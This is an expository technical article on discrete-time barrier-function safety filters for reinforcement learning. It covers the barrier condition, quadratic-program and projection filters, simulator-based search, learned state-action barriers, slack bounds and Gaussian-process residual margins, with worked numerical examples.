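# Discrete-Time Barrier-Function Safety Filters in Reinforcement Learning Training

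## Why filter an agent's actions during training, and what is a discrete-time barrier condition?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes a machine's condition, chooses what the machine should do next and receives a score for the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to increase the total score. A discrete-time barrier-function safety filter checks each choice before the machine carries it out, using a model to predict the next measured state. If that state would be unsafe, or too close to unsafe, the filter substitutes a different choice. The filter is meant to keep the machine intact while the agent is still learning, when its choices are worst.

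### The training loop

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the machine at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *action* is the command the agent sends, such as an acceleration, and the *reward* is the score it receives. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by drawing from a probability distribution. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

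Some of the randomness is deliberate. An agent that always repeated the best action it had found so far could miss a better one, so training algorithms make it try other actions too. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the safety problem to this trade-off, because an agent that explores may take an unsafe action for the sake of a higher reward later.

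Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each crash, or requiring the training algorithm to keep the average number of crashes below a limit, can produce a fairly safe policy by the end of training. These methods do much less to prevent crashes at the beginning, because an agent without a model of the machine has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) argue that a real machine would break before the agent had learned to control it well. They say this is why most successes with physical systems up to then had come in simulation, where an agent can fail many times.

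The argument is strongest when learning takes place on the machine itself. A developer who trains entirely in simulation and then freezes the policy may still want a filter at deployment, but unsafe actions during training do no physical damage. Guerrier and colleagues give two reasons why simulation does not fully remove the need for a filter during learning. Simulators differ from the real world, so a policy may behave differently outside them. And a machine whose surroundings keep changing must keep learning, and therefore exploring, while in service. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, add the cases of drones navigating unknown environments and applications with people present.

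### The timing of one control step

A digital controller acts at regular intervals. The *control period*, Δt, is the time between one decision by the agent and the next, and the *control rate* is 1/Δt. A period of 20 milliseconds gives a rate of 50 decisions a second, or 50 Hz. With a safety filter, one control step runs as follows.

1. Sensors measure the state sₖ, where k counts the control steps.
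2. The policy outputs a *proposed action*.
3. The filter passes the proposed action on if it meets the safety condition, and otherwise solves a small optimization problem to find the closest action that does. The result is the *executed action*, aₖ.
4. The machine applies aₖ, unchanged, for the whole of Δt. Engineers call this a *zero-order hold*.
5. Sensors measure the new state sₖ₊₁, the agent receives its reward, and the loop starts again.

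The next-state map sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, aₖ) gives the machine's state after it starts in sₖ and holds action aₖ for a time Δt. It doesn't describe the path between the two states. F depends on Δt, since a car that brakes for twice as long ends up in a different state. In Kushwaha and Biron's notation, the agent's state is likewise the physical state at the sampling instants.

Simulators also use a second, usually shorter interval called the *physics step*, which is the time step at which they integrate the motion. An example in the source code of mjlab, a library for training simulated robots, uses 2-millisecond physics steps and ten steps per decision, for a control period of 20 milliseconds. According to the documentation of Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, the shorter step keeps the simulation stable, and users can set the two intervals independently. The one-legged Hopper robot in Gymnasium, a widely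 used collection of training tasks, has four physics steps per decision by default. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends a control period between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. Shorter periods allow more precise movement, but the agent then needs more actions to reach a goal.

When the simulator takes ten physics steps per decision, the simulated robot passes through nine intermediate states that neither the policy nor the filter receives. A real machine passes through a continuum of such states. Some simulations have no intermediate states. In the pendulum experiment by Cheng and colleagues, for example, the equations of motion update the angle directly from one decision to the next.

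### Safe sets and forward invariance

A filter needs a definition of safety that a computer can check. This is usually a function h that assigns each state a number, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The *safe set* is then C = {s : h(s) ≥ 0}. (Some authors, such as Kushwaha and Biron, use the opposite sign.) In a car-following simulation, Cheng and colleagues require a distance of 2 metres between cars, so for the car ahead, h can be the gap minus 2 metres. Their pendulum has to stay within 1 radian of upright, so if θ is its angle from upright, the state is safe when the two functions 1 − θ and 1 + θ are both at least zero.

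A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. This depends on the controller as well as the machine, since the gap stays above 2 metres only if the driver brakes in time. For systems that evolve in steps, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) defines a set as forward invariant if, whenever s₀ lies in the set, sₖ also lies in it for every step k.

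Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, in continuous time, a controller can keep the state inside a closed and bounded set exactly when, at every point of the boundary, some action keeps the motion from pointing outwards. Checking the boundary is enough because a continuous path must cross it to leave the set. In discrete time, the state can be well inside the set at one step and outside at the next. *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets* (Freire and Nicotra, 2023) points out that the discrete-time condition must therefore cover every state in the set.

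### The two barrier conditions

Barrier conditions turn forward invariance into an inequality on the current state and action. The *continuous-time barrier condition* is

dh/dt ≥ −α h at every instant, with α > 0.

The barrier condition lets h fall, but the maximum rate shrinks in proportion to h. Guerrier and colleagues consider a simpler rule, which forbids h from falling at all, too restrictive because the machine could never give up any of its safety margin to do its work. In the car example, with α equal to 1 per second, h is 10 at a gap of 12 metres, so the gap may close at up to 10 metres a second. At 3 metres it may close at up to 1 metre a second, and at 2 metres it may not close any further. The condition keeps the state safe because the derivative of e^(αt) h(t) is never negative. It follows that h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0), so h stays at or above zero if it starts there.

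The trouble is the phrase "at every instant". A controller that decides once per Δt cannot check the condition continuously, and Schilliger, Haenggi and colleagues (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC*, name this as the reason for their own work on discrete-time controllers. The *discrete-time barrier condition* replaces the derivative with a difference between one control step and the next. It requires h(sₖ₊₁) − h(sₖ) ≥ −η h(sₖ), or equivalently

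h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ), with η between 0 and 1.

The decay parameter η is the fraction of the current margin that the machine may use up in one step. If the gap is 12 metres and η = 0.1, the next measured gap must be at least 11 metres. With η = 1, it must be at least 2 metres, and with η = 0, the gap may not shrink.

Forward invariance follows in two lines. Apply the condition at step k, then at the step before, and so on back to the start:

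h(sₖ) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ₋₁) ≥ (1 − η)^2 h(sₖ₋₂) ≥ … ≥ (1 − η)^k h(s₀).

Since 1 − η is not negative, multiplying by it preserves the direction of each inequality, so if h(s₀) ≥ 0, then every h(sₖ) ≥ 0. Cosner and colleagues interpret this result as a limit on how fast h can decay, which is no faster than a geometric sequence that never goes below zero. For the car with η = 0.1, the gap after ten steps is at least 2 + 10 × 0.9^10, or about 5.5 metres.

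The argument bounds h only at the sampled states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It therefore establishes *sampled-time safety*, which means safety at the control steps, but does not establish safety between them.

Experiments that use the same η at different control rates also impose quite different limits on the machine. With η = 0.1, a controller at 10 Hz may let h fall to 35 per cent of its initial value within a second (0.9^10), while one at 50 Hz may let it fall to about 0.5 per cent (0.9^50). If the continuous-time condition holds throughout a control period Δt, the discrete one follows with η = 1 − e^(−αΔt). The converse does not hold, because the discrete condition constrains h only at the end of the period.

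Cheng and colleagues describe η as a measure of how strongly the barrier pushes the state inwards. That description fits a state outside the safe set, where h is negative. There, η = 1 requires a return within one step, and a small η allows a slow one. Inside the set, however, a larger η leaves the agent more freedom. The geometric bound covers both cases. If h(s₀) is negative and η is above zero, the right-hand side rises towards zero as k grows, so the state is driven back towards the safe set.

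### Where the discrete condition came from

Control theorists first developed barrier functions for continuous time. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended them to discrete time and applied them to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. In continuous time, the search for a safe action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Agrawal and Sreenath noted that the discrete condition generally leads to a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve. This difficulty can arise even when the dynamics are linear, according to *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which discusses accepting a gap between theory and implementation as one response.

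Within months, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied the condition to reinforcement learning. Their January 2018 paper, *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, combines it with a model that the robot learns as it moves. They tested the method on a physical brushbot, a robot whose dynamics are complex and change over time. They assumed that these changes would sometimes push the robot out of the safe set, so they dropped the requirement that h(s₀) ≥ 0 and used the condition both to return the robot to the safe set and to keep it there.

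In 2019, Cheng and colleagues applied the condition to *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves its policy from experience without a model of the machine. They call their algorithm the first to combine the two, though they don't claim the first use of barriers in reinforcement learning, and they cite Ohnishi and colleagues among their model-based predecessors. Their design still uses a model in the filter, but the learning algorithm can be any standard one. They tested two learning algorithms on the simulated pendulum and on the fourth car in a simulated line of five.

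Later work has changed the learned models more than the inequality. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same condition, with γ in place of η, for a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor. They object that earlier work on filters, including that of Cheng and colleagues, often assumed that the unknown part of the dynamics depends on the state but not on the action. If that assumption is wrong, the safety guarantee may be invalid.

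### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof above is correct, so any doubt about a filter must concern the proof's premises. One premise is that the filter knows the next-state map F. The filter must evaluate h(F(sₖ, a)) before the machine moves, but in practice it has only an approximation of F. Cheng and colleagues deliberately gave their pendulum filter a model with the mass and length both 40 per cent too large, and relied on a learned correction to compensate. Near the edge of the safe set, a small error in the approximation can make the predicted h slightly positive when the real h is slightly negative.

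The proof also assumes that, at every state in the safe set, some action satisfies the condition. A function h with this property is a *discrete-time control barrier function*, and an h that looks sensible may lack it. A car approaching a parked lorry at 30 metres a second, with a gap of 2.1 metres, has h = 0.1 and counts as safe, yet no brakes can keep h above zero. Freire and Nicotra call a function a "candidate" if it marks out the acceptable states without this guarantee. They report that engineers commonly use such candidates, in which case the filter can reach a state where no action is permitted. Cheng and colleagues list having a valid safe set in advance as a significant assumption of their method.

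The remaining premise is that the system stays safe between control steps. Suppose a robot arm starts a control period on one side of a thin post and ends it on the other, equally far away. The arm hits the post on the way, but h has the same positive value at both measurements, so the discrete-time condition holds for any η.

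## How does the filter choose the executed action?

When a proposed action fails the barrier condition, the filter has to find the closest action that passes. A standard solver does this quickly and reliably if the set of permitted actions has flat sides. If the set is curved, a solver may take longer, return an action that is not the closest, or fail to find any permitted action. We assume for now that the filter has an exact next-state map F, so there are no model errors.

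### The quadratic program

For many machines, the next state is a linear function of the action once the current state is fixed. Such dynamics are *control-affine*:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ) + g(sₖ) aₖ.

Here f(sₖ) is the state the machine would reach with an action of zero, and the matrix g(sₖ) describes how each component of the action shifts that state. Cheng and colleagues pair these dynamics with an *affine* barrier, h(s) = pᵀs + q, where p is a fixed vector and q a fixed number, so the barrier's boundary is flat. Their pendulum's limit 1 − θ ≥ 0 has this form. If the state consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity, then p = (−1, 0) and q = 1.

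Substituting both into the discrete-time barrier condition gives

pᵀf(sₖ) + pᵀg(sₖ) a + q ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ).

The filter has just measured sₖ, so a is the only unknown. Moving the known terms to the right leaves

cᵀa ≥ b, where c = g(sₖ)ᵀp and b = (1 − η) h(sₖ) − pᵀf(sₖ) − q.

The permitted actions therefore fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If âₖ is the proposed action, the filter solves the following problem for a and ε:

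minimize ‖a − âₖ‖² + K ε

subject to cᵀa ≥ b − ε, a_low ≤ a ≤ a_high and ε ≥ 0.

The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal. The limits a_low and a_high are the smallest and largest actions the motors can deliver. The *slack* ε is the amount by which the filter may break the barrier condition if no action within these limits satisfies it, and K is a very large penalty that discourages using slack. Cheng and colleagues suggest a K of about 10^12 and report that the exact value hardly matters.

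A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*. This one is also convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Each additional affine barrier adds one linear constraint, and the pendulum needs two barriers, one for each side.

### One filtering step in numbers

For example, suppose a small robot moves in a plane at exactly the velocity it receives. Its state s is its position in metres, its action a is the velocity (vₓ, v_y), and its next state is s + Δt a. A straight wall crosses the plane diagonally, and h is the robot's distance from it. The unit vector p = (−0.6, −0.8) points away from the wall. The time step Δt is 0.02 seconds, η = 0.1, and h(sₖ) = 0.05, so the robot is 5 centimetres from the wall.

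1. The barrier condition requires a next distance of at least 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 metres. The robot may use up 5 millimetres in 20 milliseconds, so it may approach the wall at up to 0.25 metres a second.
2. The agent proposes (1.0, 0.5). The approach speed would be 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre a second, and the next distance only 0.03 metres. The proposal fails.
3. The filter removes the excess approach speed of 0.75 metres a second by adding 0.75 × (−0.6, −0.8). The executed action is (0.55, −0.10).
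4. The robot moves, and its new distance from the wall is 0.045 metres, exactly the minimum.

The filter changes only the part of the velocity that points towards the wall. The robot's speed along the wall stays at 0.5 metres a second, so the robot slides along the wall instead of stopping.

The optimization must include actuator limits as constraints. Suppose this robot cannot deliver a negative v_y. Rounding the executed action up to (0.55, 0) would give an approach speed of 0.33 metres a second, which breaks the barrier condition. With the limit included, the quadratic program returns about (0.42, 0), with an approach speed of 0.25 metres a second.

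### What changes when the barrier is curved

The derivation above needs an affine h. If h is curved, h(f(sₖ) + g(sₖ) a) is no longer linear in a, and the permitted actions don't fill a half-space. The filter's optimization problem then becomes the nonlinear program that Agrawal and Sreenath described in 2017.

If a control-affine robot has to stay inside a circular arena, the permitted actions form a convex set with a curved edge, which convex solvers handle well. Keeping a robot outside a round obstacle is harder because the permitted actions may not form a convex set. Suppose a drone is 0.5 metres from the centre of a post directly ahead, the post has a radius of 0.2 metres, and h is the distance to its surface. Let Δt = 0.1 seconds and η = 1, so that the next state only has to lie outside the post. If the drone flies forwards at 4 metres a second and to the left at 3, it finishes the step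 0.32 metres from the centre, which is safe. Flying to the right at the same speeds is equally safe. The average of these two actions is 4 metres a second straight ahead, which puts the drone 0.1 metres from the centre, inside the post. The set of permitted actions is therefore not convex, and a solver that starts on one side of the post may never find an action on the other side that is closer to the proposed one.

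*State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a barrier with a convenient shape can lead to a non-convex problem if the next state depends nonlinearly on the action. The problem becomes harder still if the barrier is a neural network.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) criticize the design of Cheng and colleagues. They argue that the discrete-time condition gives a quadratic program only for affine barriers, and that in collision avoidance these barriers can describe only polytopes (shapes with flat faces).

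Even a flat-sided obstacle is hard to encode in one quadratic program, because the program enforces all its affine constraints at once. This works for keeping a robot inside a box, but a robot outside the box only has to be beyond one face and cannot be beyond all of them at the same time. A filter would have to choose a face at each step and enforce only that constraint, or solve a separate program for each face and keep the best solution.

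Emam and colleagues avoid the restriction by returning to the continuous-time condition. The rate of change of h is its gradient ∇h(s), the vector of its slopes, multiplied by the state's velocity. For control-affine dynamics, this product is linear in the action even when h is curved, because the filter evaluates the gradient only at the current state. The filter can therefore still use a quadratic program, but its condition applies to the present instant instead of the next measured state.

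### Projecting onto one half-space

If there is only one linear constraint and no actuator limit, the filter does not need a solver. The closest permitted action is

a = âₖ if cᵀâₖ ≥ b, and otherwise a = âₖ + (b − cᵀâₖ) c / ‖c‖².

The second case moves the proposal straight to the boundary of the half-space, as in step 3 of the robot example. The formula does not work if c = 0, meaning that the action has no effect on h within one step.

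*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this projection to train a walking humanoid robot and a simpler simulated agent that drives around obstacles. The researchers run 4,096 copies of the simulation in parallel, each needing a filtered action at every step, so they consider a numerical solver too computationally demanding. Like Emam and colleagues, they replace the discrete condition with the continuous-time one, ∇h(s)ᵀv ≥ −α h(s), where v is the commanded velocity. The allowed velocities then form a half-space even when the obstacles are round.

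For the drone and the post, the linear condition is stricter than the exact one. The gradient at the drone's position points directly away from the post, so the linear condition limits only the forward speed. If α is 1/Δt, the limit is 3 metres a second, and the filter rejects both of the sideways manoeuvres that the exact condition allows. The linear condition is stricter because the distance to a round post is a convex function, which never falls below its tangent. In a circular arena, the tangent overestimates the remaining margin, so the linear condition can accept actions that the exact condition rejects.

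A single half-space also covers only one obstacle at a time. In the navigation task of Yang and colleagues, h is the smallest of the distances to all obstacles and walls, so its gradient depends only on the nearest one. When the projection pushes the agent away from the nearest obstacle, the new action can point toward the second nearest. A quadratic program with one constraint per obstacle would account for every obstacle.

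### Searching through a simulator

The methods so far need formulas for f and g. A physics simulator provides no such formulas, but it can compute the next state for any action a user tries. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a filter on this ability alone. In the notation used here, their condition is

h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ min{h(sₖ) + δ, 0}, with δ ≥ 0.

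Inside the safe set, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition is the discrete-time barrier condition with η = 1. Outside it, h has to rise by at least δ at each step until it reaches zero.

If the proposed action is unsafe, the closest safe one lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. Zhao and colleagues look for this boundary with a routine called AdamBA, short for Adaptive Momentum Boundary Approximation:

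1. Start at the proposed action and draw several random directions in the space of actions.
2. Move along each direction and ask the simulator whether the resulting action is safe. Double the step length after every unsafe answer. Drop the direction if it leaves the actuator limits.
3. Once a safe action turns up, the boundary lies between it and the last unsafe one. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat until the two ends are closer than a chosen tolerance.
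4. Return the safe end for each direction. The filter executes the one closest to the proposal.

In the earlier wall example, the proposed approach speed was 1.0 metre a second and the limit was 0.25. If the search moves straight away from the wall, with a first step of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.15, it tries 0.8 and 0.4, which are unsafe, and then −0.4, which is safe. It then tries the midpoints 0.0 (safe), 0.2 (safe) and 0.3 (unsafe). The ends are now 0.2 and 0.3, which are within the tolerance, so the search stops and returns 0.2, slightly below the limit. This takes six simulator queries for one direction.

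All the random directions may miss the safe actions, particularly if few actions are safe. The algorithm then lays a grid over the whole space of actions and refines it until one grid point, the anchor, turns out to be safe. A further AdamBA search runs from the proposal towards the anchor. Because its steps double in length, it can jump over a narrow safe region, in which case the algorithm searches backwards from the anchor instead. Zhao and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a safe action after finitely many queries whenever the set of safe actions is non-empty. (They treat the question of when it is non-empty separately, through the design of h.)

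A finite number of queries can still be too many for one control period. One test robot has four legs and 12 action components, so a grid with only ten points per component would have a trillion points. The proof guarantees only a safe action near the boundary along the directions searched, which may not be the closest safe action. The filter must also be able to set the simulator to the robot's current state, try an action and return to that state. In the experiments, the filter uses the same simulator that runs the training task, so its predictions are exact. A filter on a physical robot would depend on a digital copy of the robot or on a learned model.

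### Learning a barrier for state-action pairs

He and colleagues take another route, which moves most of the work to a stage before the filter runs. An ordinary barrier h(s) rates states, so the filter has to predict the next state before it can rate an action. A *state-action barrier function* H(s, a) rates the action directly, and the filter only has to find the closest action with H(s, a) ≥ 0. (He and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The definition has three parts:

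- There is a non-empty set of states that all meet the original safety constraints.
- At every state in the set, at least one action has H(s, a) ≥ 0.
- Every such action leads to a next state that is also in the set.

Any valid barrier h provides one example, H(s, a) = h(F(s, a)), but that is the awkward function the filter was trying to avoid. The advantage comes from approximating it by a function with a convenient shape:

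H(s, a) = u(s) + w(s)ᵀa − aᵀM(s)a.

Neural networks compute the number u, the vector w and the matrix M from the state. The networks can be as complicated as necessary, because the filter evaluates them once per step and treats their outputs as constants. As long as M is positive semidefinite, which the networks' design can ensure, the permitted actions form a convex set. The constraint is quadratic instead of linear, but every local solution is still a global one.

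Making H quadratic in the action reduces its accuracy, since a quadratic cannot match every shape. He et al. compensate with a margin. Suppose that at every state in the set some action has a true value of at least m, and that the learned H is never wrong by more than e. The filter then requires a learned value of at least m − e, which the action above always meets. Any action that meets this requirement has a true value of at least m − 2e, which is nonnegative if e is at most m/2. The next state is then also in the set, and the same argument applies there.

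The article tests the idea on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with a control period of 0.05 seconds. The 551 starting states all lie close to the edge of the safe set. The article's preprint, *State-action control barrier functions* (2023), gives results for three controllers, including one from approximate dynamic programming, a form of reinforcement learning. The following figures are for that controller.

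| Filter | Runs without a violation | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.02 ms |
| Ordinary barrier, neural network | 40% | 2.4 ms |
| State-action barrier, quadratic | 47% | 1.1 ms |
| State-action barrier, quadratic, with margin m | 100% | 1.0 ms |
| State-action barrier, unrestricted network, with margin m | 92% | 2.0 ms |

Halving the computing time makes little practical difference here, since even 2.4 milliseconds is a small part of a 50-millisecond control period. The margin matters far more. The last two rows also show a drawback of non-convexity. An unrestricted network can fit the true function better, but the solver sometimes returned poor solutions, and He and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to this. They studied already trained controllers, so the figures do not describe safety during training.

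In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the same group removes the model as well. One of their methods learns H from recorded transitions by reinforcement learning, using the equation

H(s, a) = min{h(s), max over a′ of H(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the recorded next state. The solution they seek is the lowest value that h will take if the controller chooses the best possible actions from the next step on. If it is at least zero, the action leaves a way to remain safe. In a simulated driving task, an agent trained without regard to safety completed 71 per cent of 141 runs without a violation. A filter with a learned model and a learned barrier raised this to 79 per cent, and the learned state-action barrier to 96 per cent.

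This does not protect a machine from the start of training. The filter must first be learned from transitions that include unsafe states and actions, and He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them will inevitably break the constraints. They suggest using a simulator for this stage. The reinforcement learning version also has no formal guarantee, since its learning error has no known bound. Their alternative version learns from a safe expert controller and has a guarantee if the error is small enough, but it is limited by the expert's mistakes. From one starting position, the expert steered the car into an obstacle, so the filter learned from it classed that position as unsafe and could not correct the agent there.

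### What slack allows

Slack keeps the quadratic program solvable when the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition. Using it violates the condition but does not necessarily make the machine unsafe. If h = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the condition requires the next h to be at least 0.45. A slack of 0.01 lowers the minimum to 0.44, which is still well inside the safe set.

Near the boundary, repeated slack adds up. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on the total. With a slack of at most ε, each step satisfies

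h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ) − ε.

Adding ε/η to both sides and rearranging gives

h(sₖ₊₁) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η) (h(sₖ) + ε/η).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η, so the enlarged set, where h ≥ −ε/η, is forward invariant at the control steps.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the state may reach h = −0.1, which is ten times the slack allowed in one step. If h is a distance in metres, that is 10 centimetres past the boundary. A machine that starts at h = 0 and uses the full slack at every step is at −0.01 after one step, −0.019 after two and about −0.065 after ten, and it approaches −0.1 without passing it. A smaller η loosens this bound because the pull back towards the boundary is weaker. With η = 0.01 and the same slack, the limit is −1.

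The result requires the slack to stay below ε at every state in the enlarged set, including the unsafe states that the enlargement added. A training log in which the slack never exceeded 0.01 doesn't establish this, because it covers only the states the agent visited.

The form of the penalty also affects whether the filter relaxes the safety constraint unnecessarily. With a linear penalty K ε and a large enough K, the slack is exactly zero whenever a permitted action exists. Emam and colleagues penalize the square of the slack. This penalty is close to zero when the slack is very small, so the optimal solution relaxes the constraint slightly even when it doesn't have to. In the simplest case, with one action component and a penalty weight l, the filter leaves a fraction 1/(1 + l) of the necessary correction undone.

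### Converting η between control rates

A value of η means little without the control period. Solving the earlier relation η = 1 − e^(−αΔt) for α gives the decay rate per second:

α = −ln(1 − η) / Δt.

For η = 0.1, the logarithm gives a maximum decay rate of 0.105 per step. The filter therefore allows h to decay at up to about 5.3 per second at 50 Hz and 2.1 per second at 20 Hz. At these rates, h halves in 0.13 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.33 seconds at 20 Hz. A robot 1 metre from a wall may approach it at up to 5 metres a second at 50 Hz, but only 2 metres a second at 20 Hz.

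To keep the same decay per second when the control period changes from Δt to Δt′, the new parameter has to be

η′ = 1 − (1 − η)^(Δt′/Δt).

| Control rate | Decay per second if η = 0.1 | η for a decay of 5.3 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 20 Hz | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| 50 Hz | 5.3 | 0.10 |
| 200 Hz | 21 | 0.026 |

Yang and colleagues use the simpler conversion η = αΔt, which is close to the exact one when αΔt is small. At 50 Hz it gives 0.105 instead of 0.10, and at 20 Hz it gives 0.26 instead of 0.23. At 5 Hz it gives 1.05, which is outside the permitted range for η.

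The bound on slack depends on the rate in the same way. Suppose weak brakes cause a shortfall of 0.5 per second, which is 0.01 per step at 50 Hz and 0.025 per step at 20 Hz. If η stays at 0.1, changing to 20 Hz moves the edge of the enlarged set from −0.1 to −0.25, but if η is converted to 0.23, the edge moves only to about −0.11.

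## How does a Gaussian-process model help when the dynamics are partly unknown?

An engineer usually has a *nominal model* rather than the exact next-state map F. This model might be textbook equations with estimated masses and lengths, and its predictions differ from the real machine's behavior. A *Gaussian process* is a regression method that learns this difference from recorded transitions. At every state, it gives a best estimate of the difference, which corrects the nominal prediction, and a standard deviation, which the filter uses to compute an extra safety margin. The margin is wide where the agent has little experience and narrows as it collects more data.

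### Learning the residual

Cheng and colleagues add an unknown term d to the control-affine dynamics:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ) + g(sₖ) aₖ + d(sₖ),

where f and g now form the nominal model. After each transition, d is the only unknown left in the equation, so subtraction gives a measurement of it:

d̂(sₖ) = sₖ₊₁ − f(sₖ) − g(sₖ) aₖ.

This difference is the *residual*. If the nominal model predicts a pendulum angle of 0.52 radians and the sensors measure 0.53, the residual is 0.01 radians.

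To generalize from recorded states to new ones, the Gaussian process uses a *kernel* k(s, s′), which expresses how closely the residuals at two states should resemble each other. In a common choice, it falls towards zero as the states move apart. Let y be the list of n recorded residuals, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between the recorded states, k* the list of kernel values between those states and a new state s, and σₙ² the variance of the measurement noise. Then

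μ(s) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k*.

The mean μ is a weighted sum of the recorded residuals. The variance σ² starts at k(s, s), the uncertainty before any data, and nearby data points lower it. Suppose the only recorded residual is 0.5, the kernel is exp(−(s − s′)²/2) and the noise variance is 0.01. At the recorded state, the mean is 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Half a unit away, they are 0.44 and 0.48. Three units away, they are about 0.01 and 1.00, almost the same as with no data.

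The formula for σ² contains the locations of the data but not the measured values y. A run of surprising residuals therefore doesn't widen the margin unless someone refits the kernel's *hyperparameters*, such as the distance over which residuals resemble each other.

### Tightening the barrier condition

Each component of the state has its own mean and deviation, so μ and σ are vectors. If every component of d lies within k_δ deviations of its mean, then for an affine barrier h(s) = pᵀs + q the worst case lowers the next h by k_δ |p|ᵀσ, where |p| contains the absolute values of p. Cheng and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold even then:

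pᵀ(f(sₖ) + g(sₖ) a + μ(sₖ)) + q − k_δ |p|ᵀσ(sₖ) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₖ).

Since μ and σ depend only on the measured state, the constraint is still linear in a, and the filter still solves a quadratic program.

In the earlier wall example, p is (−0.6, −0.8) and the robot may move up to 5 millimetres closer to the wall in a 20-millisecond step. Suppose μ is zero and both components of σ are 1 millimetre. Then |p|ᵀσ is 1.4 millimetres, and with k_δ = 2 the margin is 2.8 millimetres. This leaves 2.2 millimetres, so the highest permitted approach speed falls from 0.25 to 0.11 metres a second. If both components of σ were 2 millimetres, the margin would be 5.6 millimetres, which exceeds the 5-millimetre limit, and the robot would have to back away.

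The algorithm keeps the Gaussian process fixed during an episode and refits it afterwards. The time needed to invert the n × n matrix grows with n³, so Cheng and colleagues use only the latest batch of about 1,000 data points. As a result, the model becomes uncertain again about regions the agent has not visited lately. The first fit happens after the first episode, so during that episode, when the policy is at its worst, the margin depends entirely on the uncertainty that the designer wrote into the kernel.

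### What the invariance lemma establishes

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under this filter, the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ if the tightened program has a solution without slack at every state in the set. They give k_δ = 2 for 95 per cent confidence.

The residual at one given state lies within two standard deviations of its mean with a probability of about 95 per cent, but forward invariance must hold at every step of a trajectory. Only errors in one direction are dangerous, and a Gaussian variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean 2.3 per cent of the time. The margin would therefore be too small at four or five steps of a 200-step episode, on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of an episode with no such step would be about 1 per cent.

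The proof does not support the figure of 95 per cent for a trajectory. However, the share of episodes that end in a crash can be lower than 99 per cent, because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated and an insufficient margin causes a violation only if the filter has let the state come close to the limit.

The standard fix is a *union bound*, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total within 5 per cent over 200 steps, each step can be allowed a failure probability of 0.025 per cent, which requires an interval of about 3.7 standard deviations instead of 2, or 3.5 if only the dangerous direction counts. Keeping the total within 5 per cent over 100 such episodes requires 4.7. At 3.7 standard deviations, the margin in the wall example grows to 5.2 millimetres, and the robot may not approach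 the wall at all.

Even this repair is incomplete, because the union bound requires the probability of a miss at the state the machine actually reaches in step k, and that state depends on the residuals at earlier steps. The trajectory therefore depends on the same function that the model may have got wrong. A policy that improves by trial and error may also settle in a region where the model is wrong, if the rewards are higher there.

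Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, argue that choosing k_δ from the confidence level alone is incorrect and can underestimate the error when data are scarce. In their experiments, a Gaussian-process filter allowed violations early in training, which they attribute to this choice. They were promoting a rival method, but the arithmetic above supports their objection.

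### Bounds that hold at every state at once

A *uniform error bound* covers a whole region of states simultaneously, so it does not matter which of them the agent visits. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|d(s) − μ(s)| ≤ √β σ(s) + γ for every s in the region, where β = 2 ln(M/δ).

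The proof covers the region with a grid of M points and applies a union bound to them. It then uses limits on how quickly d, μ and σ can change between grid points, and these limits add the term γ. A finer grid makes γ smaller and raises β only logarithmically.
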